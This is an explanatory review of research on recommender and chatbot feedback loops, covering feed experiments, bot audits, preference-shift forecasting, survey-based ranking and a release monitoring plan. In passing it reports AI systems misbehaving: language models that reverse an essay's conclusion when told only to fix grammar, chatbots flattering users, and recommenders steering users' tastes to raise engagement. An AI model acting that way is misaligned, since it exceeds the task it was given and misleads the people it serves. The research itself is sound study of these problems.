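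After three days without any changes, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, while control groups kept their normal feeds. A week later, people who had seen fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of rising polarisation among Americans, but that comparison depends on how slowly the national average moves as well as on the size of the effect.

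The margins of error almost reach zero, and the one for the reduction runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But the opposite treatments had opposite effects, and surveys placed inside the feed gave similar results, so the effects are unlikely to be due to chance. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it is unknown how long the warmth lasted. Anger and sadness changed by about four or five points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but the final survey found no significant difference in either. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also warns against generalising from the experiment, because it took place during the most heated phase of an election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

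This result doesn't contradict the one from X's own algorithm. Piccardi and colleagues removed 91% of one kind of post and left the rest of the feed unchanged. X's algorithm differs from a chronological feed in many ways, such as showing more entertainment and fewer posts from news organisations, and the effects of some of those differences may offset each other.

### Twenty-three minutes on a copy of YouTube

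In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) let people choose their own videos but controlled the recommendations. They built a website that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants started with one video and then chose four more, each from a set of four recommendations. For half of the participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the rest, the recommendations were split evenly between the two sides. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and again straight afterwards.

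The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals who got them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose liberal videos 12 points less often. This could have happened without any change in taste, since people choosing at random would also have shifted by about 12 points.

Attitudes hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and most estimates were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. In one experiment, conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The fourth experiment showed people a fixed sequence of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the increase in extremity made no detectable difference. In some of the experiments, however, moderates who started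 with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one, which shows that the surveys could detect persuasion when it happened.

The four experiments, which had 8,883 participants in total, are evidence against the popular claim that YouTube's recommendations quickly radicalise ordinary viewers. The results do not cover months of use, small groups who are easily influenced, or recommendations based on a person's own history. A longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues, described by Liu and colleagues, had a similar result. It nudged more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users towards balanced news, and they watched more of it without any detectable change in their attitudes.

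### What bots can separate

When someone watches a lot of extreme videos, the recommender may have led them there or they may have gone looking for them. Researchers distinguish these cases using bots, automated accounts that watch videos according to fixed rules. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) gave bots the viewing histories of real YouTube users and then had them follow the recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of what a user goes on to watch is radical, compared with 18% for a bot with the same history. The recommendations alone account for the 18%, and the user's own choices add the other 12 percentage points.

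*YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes Manoel Ribeiro, one of the researchers behind a bot study, as saying that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they typically do. The study also found that YouTube soon stops recommending extreme videos to an account that switches to moderate ones. According to Liu and colleagues, however, Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 bots and argued that YouTube directs right-wing users to extreme content, although the videos became only slightly more extreme along the way.

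Bots can also reveal a slant in what a platform recommends. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* describes an experiment with 360 bots, 60 for each of six political groups from far left to far right. Every bot had a new account, so its recommendations could reflect only what it had watched. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* also used bots, and found a skew towards Republican content. It checked whether popularity could explain the skew by calculating which videos the bots would have seen if recommendations had depended only on measures such as views, likes and shares. However, earlier recommendations helped to produce those views and likes, so popularity is not a neutral baseline.

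The same problem affects the 12 points in the example. A real user's choices may reflect tastes acquired from years of recommendations, so the part attributed to the user in a bot study could still be partly due to the recommender. Since bots have no tastes of their own, bot studies can measure only exposure. They can rule out the claim that a recommender pushes people towards some kind of content, but if it does push them, researchers still have to find out whether real people change.

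### When people learn from a biased AI

Experiments on AI output have come closer to testing a whole feedback loop. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, started with a task with a right answer. Fifty people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

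Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on those answers, and it classified groups of faces as "more sad" 65% of the time. New participants then did the task, first alone and then with the network. In each round with the network, they gave an initial answer, saw the network's, and could then change their own. Working alone, they answered "more sad" 50% of the time. With the network, their initial answers were "more sad" 56% of the time on average, and 61% by the last block of trials.

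The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If 53% of the answers were "more sad" regardless of the face, a network would be right most often by always answering "more sad". When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on random answers with this bias, it did so. When they trained one on accurate answers with the same bias, the bias stayed at 3 points. A recommender that always shows a person's most likely choice exaggerates a slight preference in the same way.

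The bias did not grow when people learned from other people instead of from the network. It grew when they worked with the network but believed it was a person, though less than when they knew it was an AI. The network's consistency and people's belief that it was an AI therefore both seem to matter. Glickman and Sharot also report that an accurate AI improved people's judgement, so the same process can correct errors.

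This is strong evidence that people can absorb a bias from an AI that learned it from other people. But Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the more biased answers, so the experiment covers only one pass through the loop. The task was also a snap judgement about faces. People may have adopted the network's answers because they wanted to be right, which is not a reason to start liking the videos a recommender shows them.

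### When the text changes and the writer may not

A writing assistant can change what people publish without changing what they think. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 participants, chosen at random, use a chatbot however they liked. About half of the 55 used it heavily, and the share of neutral essays was 69% higher among them than in the group without a chatbot.

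That figure compares people who chose to rely on the chatbot with everyone in the other group, so it loses the benefit of random assignment. People with no strong view on money may have been happier to let a chatbot write for them. Random assignment supports a comparison that includes all 55, where the increase would be about 34% if the light users were neutral as often as people without a chatbot.

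A second test avoids this problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after expert feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues later gave the same drafts and feedback to three language models. The students' revisions were small and went in various directions, while the models' revisions were larger and all moved the essays in the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and a model told to fix the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

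These results are about the text of the essays, and the researchers did not test whether the writers' own views on money had become more neutral. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written without help. A company that asked only about satisfaction would have missed these problems.

Edited text can still affect other people's decisions. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review by a person and one that a detection program attributed to a language model. The reviews attributed to a model gave scores a point higher on average and focused less on whether the work was clear or significant. A field's standards could drift this way even if no reviewer changed their mind about what makes a good paper.

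There is some evidence that writing with a language model can influence writers' opinions too, from an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) cited by Qiu and colleagues. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises work by Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that flattering replies can make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, while also making them trust and prefer the chatbot more. As with Alice and her assistant, replies that people approve of can also do harm.

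### The lock-in hypothesis

The largest claim about AI output is that a whole population can become permanently confident of something false. In a mathematical model by Qiu and colleagues, this happens to people and the language model they consult once the feedback between them passes a threshold. Each belief in the model has a level of confidence, and when people combine beliefs, they give more weight to those held with more confidence.

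The problem lies in how confidence adds up:

person's confidence = confidence from own observations + λ₂ × (language model's last confidence)

language model's confidence = confidence from own observations + λ₁ × (sum of everyone's last confidence)

As before, λ₁ is the weight the language model gives to each person, and λ₂ is the weight people give to the model. Confidence passes from people to the model and back in two rounds, which multiplies it by (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ when there are N − 1 people.

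With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the multiplier is 1.21. After 100 rounds, people's initial confidence is counted nearly 14,000 times, while each person's observations have increased only a hundredfold. Their early errors therefore outweigh everything they learn later. If both weights are 0.09, the multiplier is 0.81, so the effect of repeated counting fades and the observations come to outweigh the initial confidence. In Qiu and colleagues' simulations, beliefs approached the truth when the multiplier was 0.9 and settled on a false value every time when it was 1.1.

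The threshold for lock-in falls as the number of users rises, but a chatbot with millions of users won't necessarily cross it. Qiu and colleagues point out that people usually give each voice less weight in a larger crowd. If the language model gave all its users together the weight of one average person, the number of users would cancel out of the formula, and lock-in would require people to trust the model more than themselves.

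In the researchers' simulation of 100 people, opinions on four topics from an online debating forum all ended up close together near one end of the range. But one small language model played all the people and the authority they consulted. The researchers also told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and no new evidence arrived from outside. Real people differ more from one another, and they argue with each other.

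### Did conversations narrow after new GPT releases?

In the WildChat data, users' messages became less diverse after some GPT releases. The data cover 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a website that passed their messages to OpenAI's models. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in the messages and arranged them in a tree, with general concepts near the top and specific ones at the ends of the branches. Their measure of diversity is low when two concepts drawn at random are usually close together on the tree. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

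If language models learn users' beliefs and pass them back, the diversity of value-related concepts among users should start to fall faster whenever a version trained on newer data arrives. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes with available data. The trends over the whole year were less consistent, with diversity falling among people using GPT-4 and rising among people using GPT-3.5.

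Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually to check whether the drops came only from a change in who was using the chatbot. Diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two, which did not include the main measure. A new version may also reply differently, which could prompt more uniform follow-up messages without changing what users believe. Another event around the same time may also explain the drops, and this is hard to rule out with only three update dates.

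Each update changed many things at once, including style and ability, so even if the updates did narrow people's ideas, what the new versions had learned from users may not be the cause. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

Researchers have suggested that AI companies could run randomised experiments, or that outsiders could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's replies. A direct test would compare two versions of a chatbot that differ only in whether they are regularly retrained on their own users' conversations. The experimenters would assign users at random and survey their opinions once a month, outside the chatbot. If opinions stayed equally varied in both groups for a year or two, that would be strong evidence against the feedback part of the hypothesis, at least for chatbots like that one.

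### How much the null results rule out

The null results are evidence against large, fast effects on political attitudes. Whether they are also evidence against slow effects depends on how quickly a small change fades, which none of the feed experiments measured. Suppose that a weekly session on a feed moves someone's opinion by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues could not have detected a shift that small. The table shows how much these weekly shifts add up to.

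| Share of the change that fades each week | After one session | After a year | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 0.005 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

A short experiment would produce the same result for all three rows, even though the first is trivial and the last describes a major change of opinion.

Experiments on individuals can also miss changes that reach everyone. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking affects what people produce as well as what they see. If angry posts do well, politicians and journalists may write more of them, and people with chronological feeds will read them too. An experiment comparing ranked and chronological feeds would then find little difference, even if both groups had become angrier. A test that turns a feed off may also miss lasting effects that happened before the test began.

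These are fair points, but anyone can use them to explain away any null result. Those who claim that feeds change people should say in advance how large the change is, how long it takes and who would show it. For example, they might predict that a year on a ranked feed shifts people's tastes in video by at least 0.1 standard deviations, and that most of the shift lasts for a month afterwards.

A study that could refute this claim would recruit people who are new to the platform and randomly assign them to the ranked feed or to one that does not learn from them. It would run for a year, keep following people who leave, and test everyone on the same page of unfamiliar videos before, during and after. With about 1,600 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1. An estimate of zero, with a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, would mean the claim is wrong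 for that platform.

To cover changes in what creators make, the study would have to assign whole communities with their own creators, such as speakers of small languages, to one feed or the other. Because people in the same community resemble each other, this takes more people than assigning them individually. If 2% of the variation in tastes lies between communities and the study follows 100 people in each, it needs about three times as many people, or 47 communities per group. Liu and colleagues think their own samples were already near the limit of what researchers can recruit for such demanding work, so a study of this size probably needs a platform's cooperation.

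A study like this would also have to measure tastes. Nearly all of the feed experiments measured political attitudes, which people often hold firmly and which news, friends and family also shape. Few people are as loyal to cooking videos, so tastes might change more easily. A null result on partisanship is therefore weak evidence about whether Ines would come to love gossip, and so is a positive result on opinions about Ukraine. None of these experiments provides an estimate of β, the speed at which tastes follow content in the model by Wei and colleagues.

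The feed experiments also didn't measure whether people approved of how their views had moved. They recorded opinions, emotions, warmth towards opponents and, on X, satisfaction with life. Many participants could not have judged whether they approved. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74% of people across all the groups said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. The researchers would have had to tell participants what had happened to their feeds before asking whether they approved of the result.

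## Forecasting and correcting drift

A year-long trial shows a feed's effects on people only after they have used it for a year. A platform would rather know them before release, so it can change the part of the loop that causes the drift.

### Forecasting a shift before release

Two years before Micah Carroll led the work on Bob and his conspiracy videos, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to make this forecast:

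1. Collect logs of what earlier recommenders offered people and what they chose.
2. Train a model to estimate a person's preferences from her history. A fixed formula turns those preferences into a probability for each choice, and training adjusts the model until the probabilities fit the choices people made.
3. Simulate the new recommender. It offers a simulated Ines some videos, she picks one, the program adds the pick to her history, and the model estimates her preferences again.
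4. Compare the simulated preferences with "safe" ones, meaning preferences that the designers have some reason to trust.
5. Retrain the recommender with a penalty for the difference.

The distance in step 4 is

D = sum over rounds t of the expected value of (x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe)

Here x_t is the item Ines picks under the new system, u_t is her preference by then, and u_t^safe is the safe preference for the same round. Each product is the item's value to someone with those preferences. If she picks a gossip video worth 0.9 under her changed preferences and 0.2 under her safe ones, that round adds 0.7 to D.

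The formula counts only what she picks. If the new feed stops showing cooking and Ines loses her taste for it but still values restoration as much as before, D stays at zero. An analyst should also compare the full preferences.

Subtracting ν × D from engagement gives the penalised score:

(1 − ν) × (value of her picks to her as she is) + ν × (value of the same picks to her safe self)

Carroll and colleagues treated two kinds of preferences as safe, those people started with and those they would have developed under random recommendations. The penalised systems were designed to maximise an equally weighted sum of three scores. The table gives the simulation results.

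| System | Value to users as they became | Value to users as they started | Value to users after a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement by shifting users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. Users with their original tastes would have found its recommendations worthless. The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05, but the penalised system was trained to raise that sum, so the increase shows that training worked, not that users were better off. Engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which the paper describes as a slight loss, though few companies would consider it slight.

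These results assume access to the true rules by which the simulated users changed. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-horizon systems on the learned model instead, the true sums were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The learned model ranked the two systems correctly and its forecast for the penalised one, 15.15, was nearly right, but it forecast 7.17 for the unpenalised one, more than double the true figure. A system trained on a model of people can exploit the model's mistakes, so the forecast may be most inflated for the system that is most important to detect.

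The researchers tested the method only on simulated users. They gave these users similar starting tastes and designed the environment so that the recommender would benefit from changing them. The logs also came from a mixture of recommenders, whereas a company that has always used one ranking has less basis for predicting how people would respond to another. The choice formula is also an assumption. If Ines plays restoration videos out of habit, the model will infer that she likes them, and the penalty will discourage the recommender from changing the habit.

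### Are preferences formed at random natural?

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare Ines with a version of herself who could see everything on the platform and choose freely from it. Nobody can do that, so they use a random feed instead, which at least isn't shaped by the recommender's objective.

But a random feed reflects what is in the catalogue. Suppose 80% of the videos are gossip. As in the two-topic example, Ines's interest in gossip starts at 0.2 and moves a tenth of the way towards her feed each round. After ten rounds of random videos, it is 0.59. The method would treat this change as her natural development and penalise a recommender that left her interest at 0.2. But gossip may fill the catalogue because an earlier ranking rewarded it, or because generated gossip costs almost nothing to make, so the supposedly neutral baseline already includes the effects of the feedback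 loop.

Random recommendations can also push people to extremes, as they did in simulations by Jiang and colleagues. Using them as a baseline gives no credit for learning either, since Ines might never have come to enjoy jazz from a random feed.

Starting preferences are also a problem, because recommendations had been shaping most users' tastes for years before the logs began. An appendix to the paper describes a way to estimate earlier preferences from later choices, but the estimate depends on the same choice formula.

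A large distance from one of these baselines is a reason to investigate a recommender before release. Training the recommender to reduce this distance is riskier, because it is then optimized to keep people near a baseline that nobody has shown to be good for them. A platform could report the distance from each of several baselines and check the forecasts against a group of real users who keep the old system.

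### Putting survey answers into the ranking

A platform can shorten its optimisation horizon instead of penalising shifts, but this leaves clickbait and flattery in place. It can also change what its score rewards. For example, Meta asks a random sample of viewers of Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, every day how well the video they just watched matches their interests. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), a small model learns to predict the answers, and the ranking gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one.

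Only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules identified as matching someone's interests did match them, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. This is evidence that a large platform can use people's survey answers without losing engagement, although it comes from Meta, which evaluated the model partly on the same question it was trained on. In the experiment on ideal preferences, however, people clicked less on the recommendations they valued more, so a platform can't count on getting both higher ratings and more engagement.

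Survey signals correct the system's estimate of a person's preferences, but they do little about a shift in the preferences themselves. Once Ines has become a gossip fan, she would say in a survey that gossip matches her interests.

How well survey answers predict behavior also depends on the question. *Retentive Relevance*, a study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions using nearly 200,000 answers from 18 countries. The questions asked whether the video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers to the last question best predicted whether people came back the next day. In a 14-day test, using predicted answers in Meta's ranking improved retention, engagement and content quality.

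However, Frankfurt's struggling addict would answer "very likely" to that question. A company that chooses the survey question that best predicts return visits will tend to pick the one that adds least to what engagement already measures. The correlation between intending to return and finding the video worth the time averaged 0.69 for videos about learning, motivation and DIY, but only 0.51 for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion. So people's plans to return were less closely related to whether they found their time well spent in the kind of content where Ines might want help.

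The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) says the use of surveys as ranking signals is "far from pervasive". Even where platforms use them, questions about single videos don't measure whether people watch too much.

### Rewarding approval across divided groups

Bridging algorithms favour posts that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. Suppose 90% of left-wing users and 10% of right-wing users approve of one post, and 45% of each group approve of another. If the groups are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, 50% against 45%. Multiplying the two rates instead gives the first post 0.09 and the second 0.20, so the second ranks higher. KGI cites Sparkable, a non-profit platform that promotes posts rated highly by users who have disagreed about other topics.

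The largest test of such ideas took place during the 2024 US election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. They randomly assigned people to a control group or one of five rankings. Two rankings promoted constructive posts, and one of these also demoted toxic ones. A third added news from credible sources, and a fourth showed political posts that contradicted stereotypes. The fifth, called Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

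Across all five rankings, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People became warmer towards their opponents and cooler towards their own side. The index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which is tiny. If the rankings had no effect and the ten main outcomes were independent, at least one outcome would still pass the usual significance test about 40% of the time. But Stray and colleagues point to two similar experiments that found reductions of 2.1 and 0.96 points, and all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction.

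Diverse Approval, the purest example of bridging, had no statistically significant effect by itself. The significant reductions came from adding news and from combining constructive posts with less toxicity. Diverse Approval reduced time on X, while the other four rankings appeared to increase it. When pooled, the five rankings increased daily use by about 19 seconds on X and reduced it by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, so fear of losing users is not a good reason for a company to reject them.

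People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly in the groups that got extra news or posts contradicting stereotypes. If endorsement is the standard, this counts against those rankings, even if they benefit public life. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the final survey had only 22% as many respondents as the first, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropouts differed between groups. The study also couldn't measure how politicians and journalists would respond if a whole platform changed its ranking. Their response might increase the effect.

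Bridging addresses hostility between groups the designer chose. It would do nothing about Ines's lost evenings, because left-wing and right-wing viewers may find celebrity gossip equally hard to resist.

### Telling the feed what to show

Users can also try to correct the system themselves. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested how well this works on TikTok. They automated accounts in the mobile app and found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, so they could compare different responses from the same starting point.

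After an account had searched for cooking and watched every cooking video it was shown, 44.5% of its next 200 videos were about cooking, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. In an initial test on copies of such an account, cooking made up 30.5% of the videos for copies that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for those that skipped them, and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history. In 15 longer runs covering cooking, fitness and sports betting, "Not Interested" reduced the topic's share of videos more than skipping did in ten runs and about as much in the other five.

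The button works, but TikTok hides it in the Share menu or behind a long press. Its effect is also easy to undo. Some accounts skipped a topic for 200 videos and then started watching it again. In 11 of the 15 runs, they got significantly more of it than accounts that continued to skip. This happened less often when accounts had pressed "Not Interested". Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse, though the topic came back because the accounts had resumed watching it. This is useful for someone who has changed her mind about cooking, but one evening of watching gambling videos can undo weeks of effort for someone trying to stop gambling. A platform could let people choose between "less of this for now" and "none until I say otherwise".

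Users can express wishes in written instructions that they can't express with clicks, such as "craft videos on weekdays, but nothing after eleven". Sora accepted such instructions. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a feed in which a survey of a person's values determines the ranking weights. The experiment reordered posts that Twitter had already selected for engagement, so the survey couldn't bring in anything Twitter had left out. Written instructions also go out of date, and the company has to decide what to do when a user asks for documentaries and then skips them all. If it follows the skips without telling the user, the instruction has no effect.

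An agent could also filter the feed for the user. This is feasible, since the extension used by Stray and colleagues intercepted the top 30 to 50 items, and the researchers' server reordered, removed or added posts before the person saw them. An agent could do the same for Ines according to her wishes. But it would work only in desktop browsers unless phone apps allowed it, and the platform would still learn from what she did in the filtered feed. If the agent's maker trained it on her ratings, it could also acquire the incentives that led chatbots to flatter their users.

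### Showing some things at random

Exploration means showing people items that the system doesn't expect to do best, to find out how they respond. It changes which items people see, and therefore what the system learns. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), an account of simulations by Kalimeris and colleagues, reports that preferences strengthened faster when the ranking was less random.

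The two-topic example shows how much exploration might be needed to correct drift. Suppose the platform fills part of the feed with equal numbers of restoration and cooking videos, and the steep ranking rule chooses the rest. Without this exploration, Ines's interest in restoration rises from 0.55 to nearly 1. It settles at about 0.95 if exploration makes up a tenth of the feed, and at about 0.82 if it makes up three-tenths. Her interests return to an even balance only if exploration makes up more than half of the feed.

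A small amount of exploration therefore does little to correct drift, and people may resent a large amount. It is more useful for measurement, because the platform can learn how exposure changes people who didn't already like a topic only by showing videos at random. Most random picks will be cheap generated videos if they fill the catalogue, so designers would do better to sample evenly across topics and creators. When the company also trains the generator, exploration can't bring back content that the generator no longer makes, and the choice of reference data matters more.

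### People who cut down to protect their tastes

Someone who notices the drift can click less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model this with an opinion x between −1 and 1. When a person clicks on a recommendation u, her opinion becomes

next x = αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u

where x₀ is her innate opinion. When she doesn't click, the recommendation drops out:

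next x = (αx₀ + βx) / (α + β)

Suppose Ines is innately indifferent to gossip (x₀ = 0), the feed always recommends it (u = 1), and α and β are both 0.3. If she clicks every time, her opinion rises to 0.40, then 0.52, and eventually settles at 0.57. If she then stops clicking, her opinion halves every round, falling back toward zero.

A user can limit how far her opinion drifts without giving up clicking completely. Under the model's adaptive policy, she clicks for a fixed number of rounds in each block of time, checks how far her opinion has moved, and clicks less in the next block if it has moved too far. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that this keeps her long-run drift within the limit she sets.

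Other people weaken this protection. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) includes a second model, which replaces the person's own last opinion with the average opinion of her friends. If Ines's friends share her innate indifference but click on everything, their opinions settle at about 0.57. Her opinion then ends up at 0.29 even if she never clicks again, so quitting prevents only half the drift.

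Whether cutting down is worth it depends on how much she values the content. The models weight the rewards of clicking by λ and subtract drift weighted by 1 − λ. If every click is worth 1, quitting beats always clicking in the long run when λ is below 0.36. With the clicking friends, λ has to be below 0.22, because she gives up the same enjoyment for less protection from drift.

Nobody has tested these theorems on people. The models assume that tastes return to an innate level when exposure stops, which largely guarantees that quitting will work. They also assume that Ines remembers what she originally wanted and still cares about it. If the feed also changed her second-order desires, she would have no wish to check whether her tastes had drifted. People who struggle with self-control may notice the drift and keep clicking, so they would do better with a limit set in advance.

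### What the law can change

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. That version can't use the system's estimate of a person, but the feedback loop remains. A feed of whatever is popular in Ines's country would satisfy the rule, and what is popular still depends on what earlier rankings promoted.

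Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that in experiments, people consistently stay longer with engagement-ranked feeds than with unranked ones, so companies have little reason to promote unranked feeds. In the experiment on X, turning the algorithm off did not reverse its effect on opinions. KGI's *Better Feeds Algorithms That Put People First* (2025), written by a group of experts, calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones false, because many better designs exist.

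Other measures concern design that keeps people watching. In 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok and Meta under the same act, covering addictive design. In the United States, New York and California passed laws that year restricting personalised feeds for children without a parent's consent, and a large group of states sued Meta in 2023 over features they said it had designed to hook young users. Opening a case does not establish a breach, and court challenges and unfinished rules can delay a law for years, so the current status of these measures is worth checking in the official record.

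Rules against autoplay or endless scrolling would make it easier for people to stop watching, which would address the gap between what they watch and what they endorse. These rules wouldn't affect what the system recommends while people are watching. A legal duty to run long trials and publish the results would cover more of the feedback loop, because it would apply regardless of what the ranking rewards.

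### A monitoring plan

Each correction can fail without anyone noticing, so a platform needs a written plan before it releases a change to its recommender or generator. The thresholds here are invented, and a company would have to justify its own.

Platforms should log every item the system showed, including those people skipped, along with its position, the version of the ranking, and the probability that the system would show it. Analysts can use these probabilities to estimate how people would respond if items appeared equally often. For example, if the system shows one video with a probability of 1% and another with 50%, analysts can weight each response to the first by 100 and each response to the second by 2. The log should also include which items are known or suspected to be generated, which items entered a generator's training data and why, and every time someone used a control or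 ignored a survey invitation.

When a platform releases a new recommender, it should keep one random group of users on the old system for at least a year and give another group, made up of new users, a feed that never learns from them. Comparing the first group with users on the new system shows what the release changed. The second group is needed because both systems may cause the same slow drift, which that comparison would miss. The platform should also keep contacting people who leave either group and, where possible, hold out a few whole communities.

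A platform should ask new users what they want from the feed before they see it, then ask a random sample of users one short question a week, varying the question. Stray and colleagues did this with five questions. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes a news service for researchers that rotates its surveys and measures each attitude with a single question to save readers' time. After three, six and twelve months, the platform should ask people to look back over the whole period. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so earlier answers may only reflect surprise. At all three points, the platform should also test for preference shifts with a neutral page of unfamiliar videos. At six and twelve months, it should also explain the process and ask users to judge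 it.

**How many people to ask.** Suppose 70% of people on the old system are glad of the time they spent. With 1,000 answers in each group, the difference between groups has a margin of error of four percentage points, so the survey could miss a real drop of three points. Reducing the margin to two points requires about 4,000 answers per group. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the experiment by Stray and colleagues, each group would have to start with about 18,000 people.

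**What should stop a release.** Halt the rollout, and return people to the old system, if any of these happens:

- The figures can't rule out a fall of more than three points in the share of people who are glad of their time. The company has to show that the release is acceptable, and a small survey that finds no harm doesn't do that.
- Engagement rises while look-back approval falls, however much revenue the change brings.
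- Approval falls sharply among the heaviest users, children or people who have asked for less of something, even if the average is steady.
- A kind of content that people say they value loses more than a quarter of its share within a month. As in the model by Wei and colleagues, waiting for a preference shift could be too late.
- Tastes on the neutral page move by more than the forecast allowed, and people object once they learn how it happened.

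A preference shift alone should not stop a release, since people may be glad to have discovered jazz, for example. If they approve of the shift after it is explained to them, and approval was at least as high before exposure, the rollout can continue. If they disapproved before exposure but approve now, the rollout should pause until someone whose pay doesn't depend on engagement decides which of the two judgments should count.
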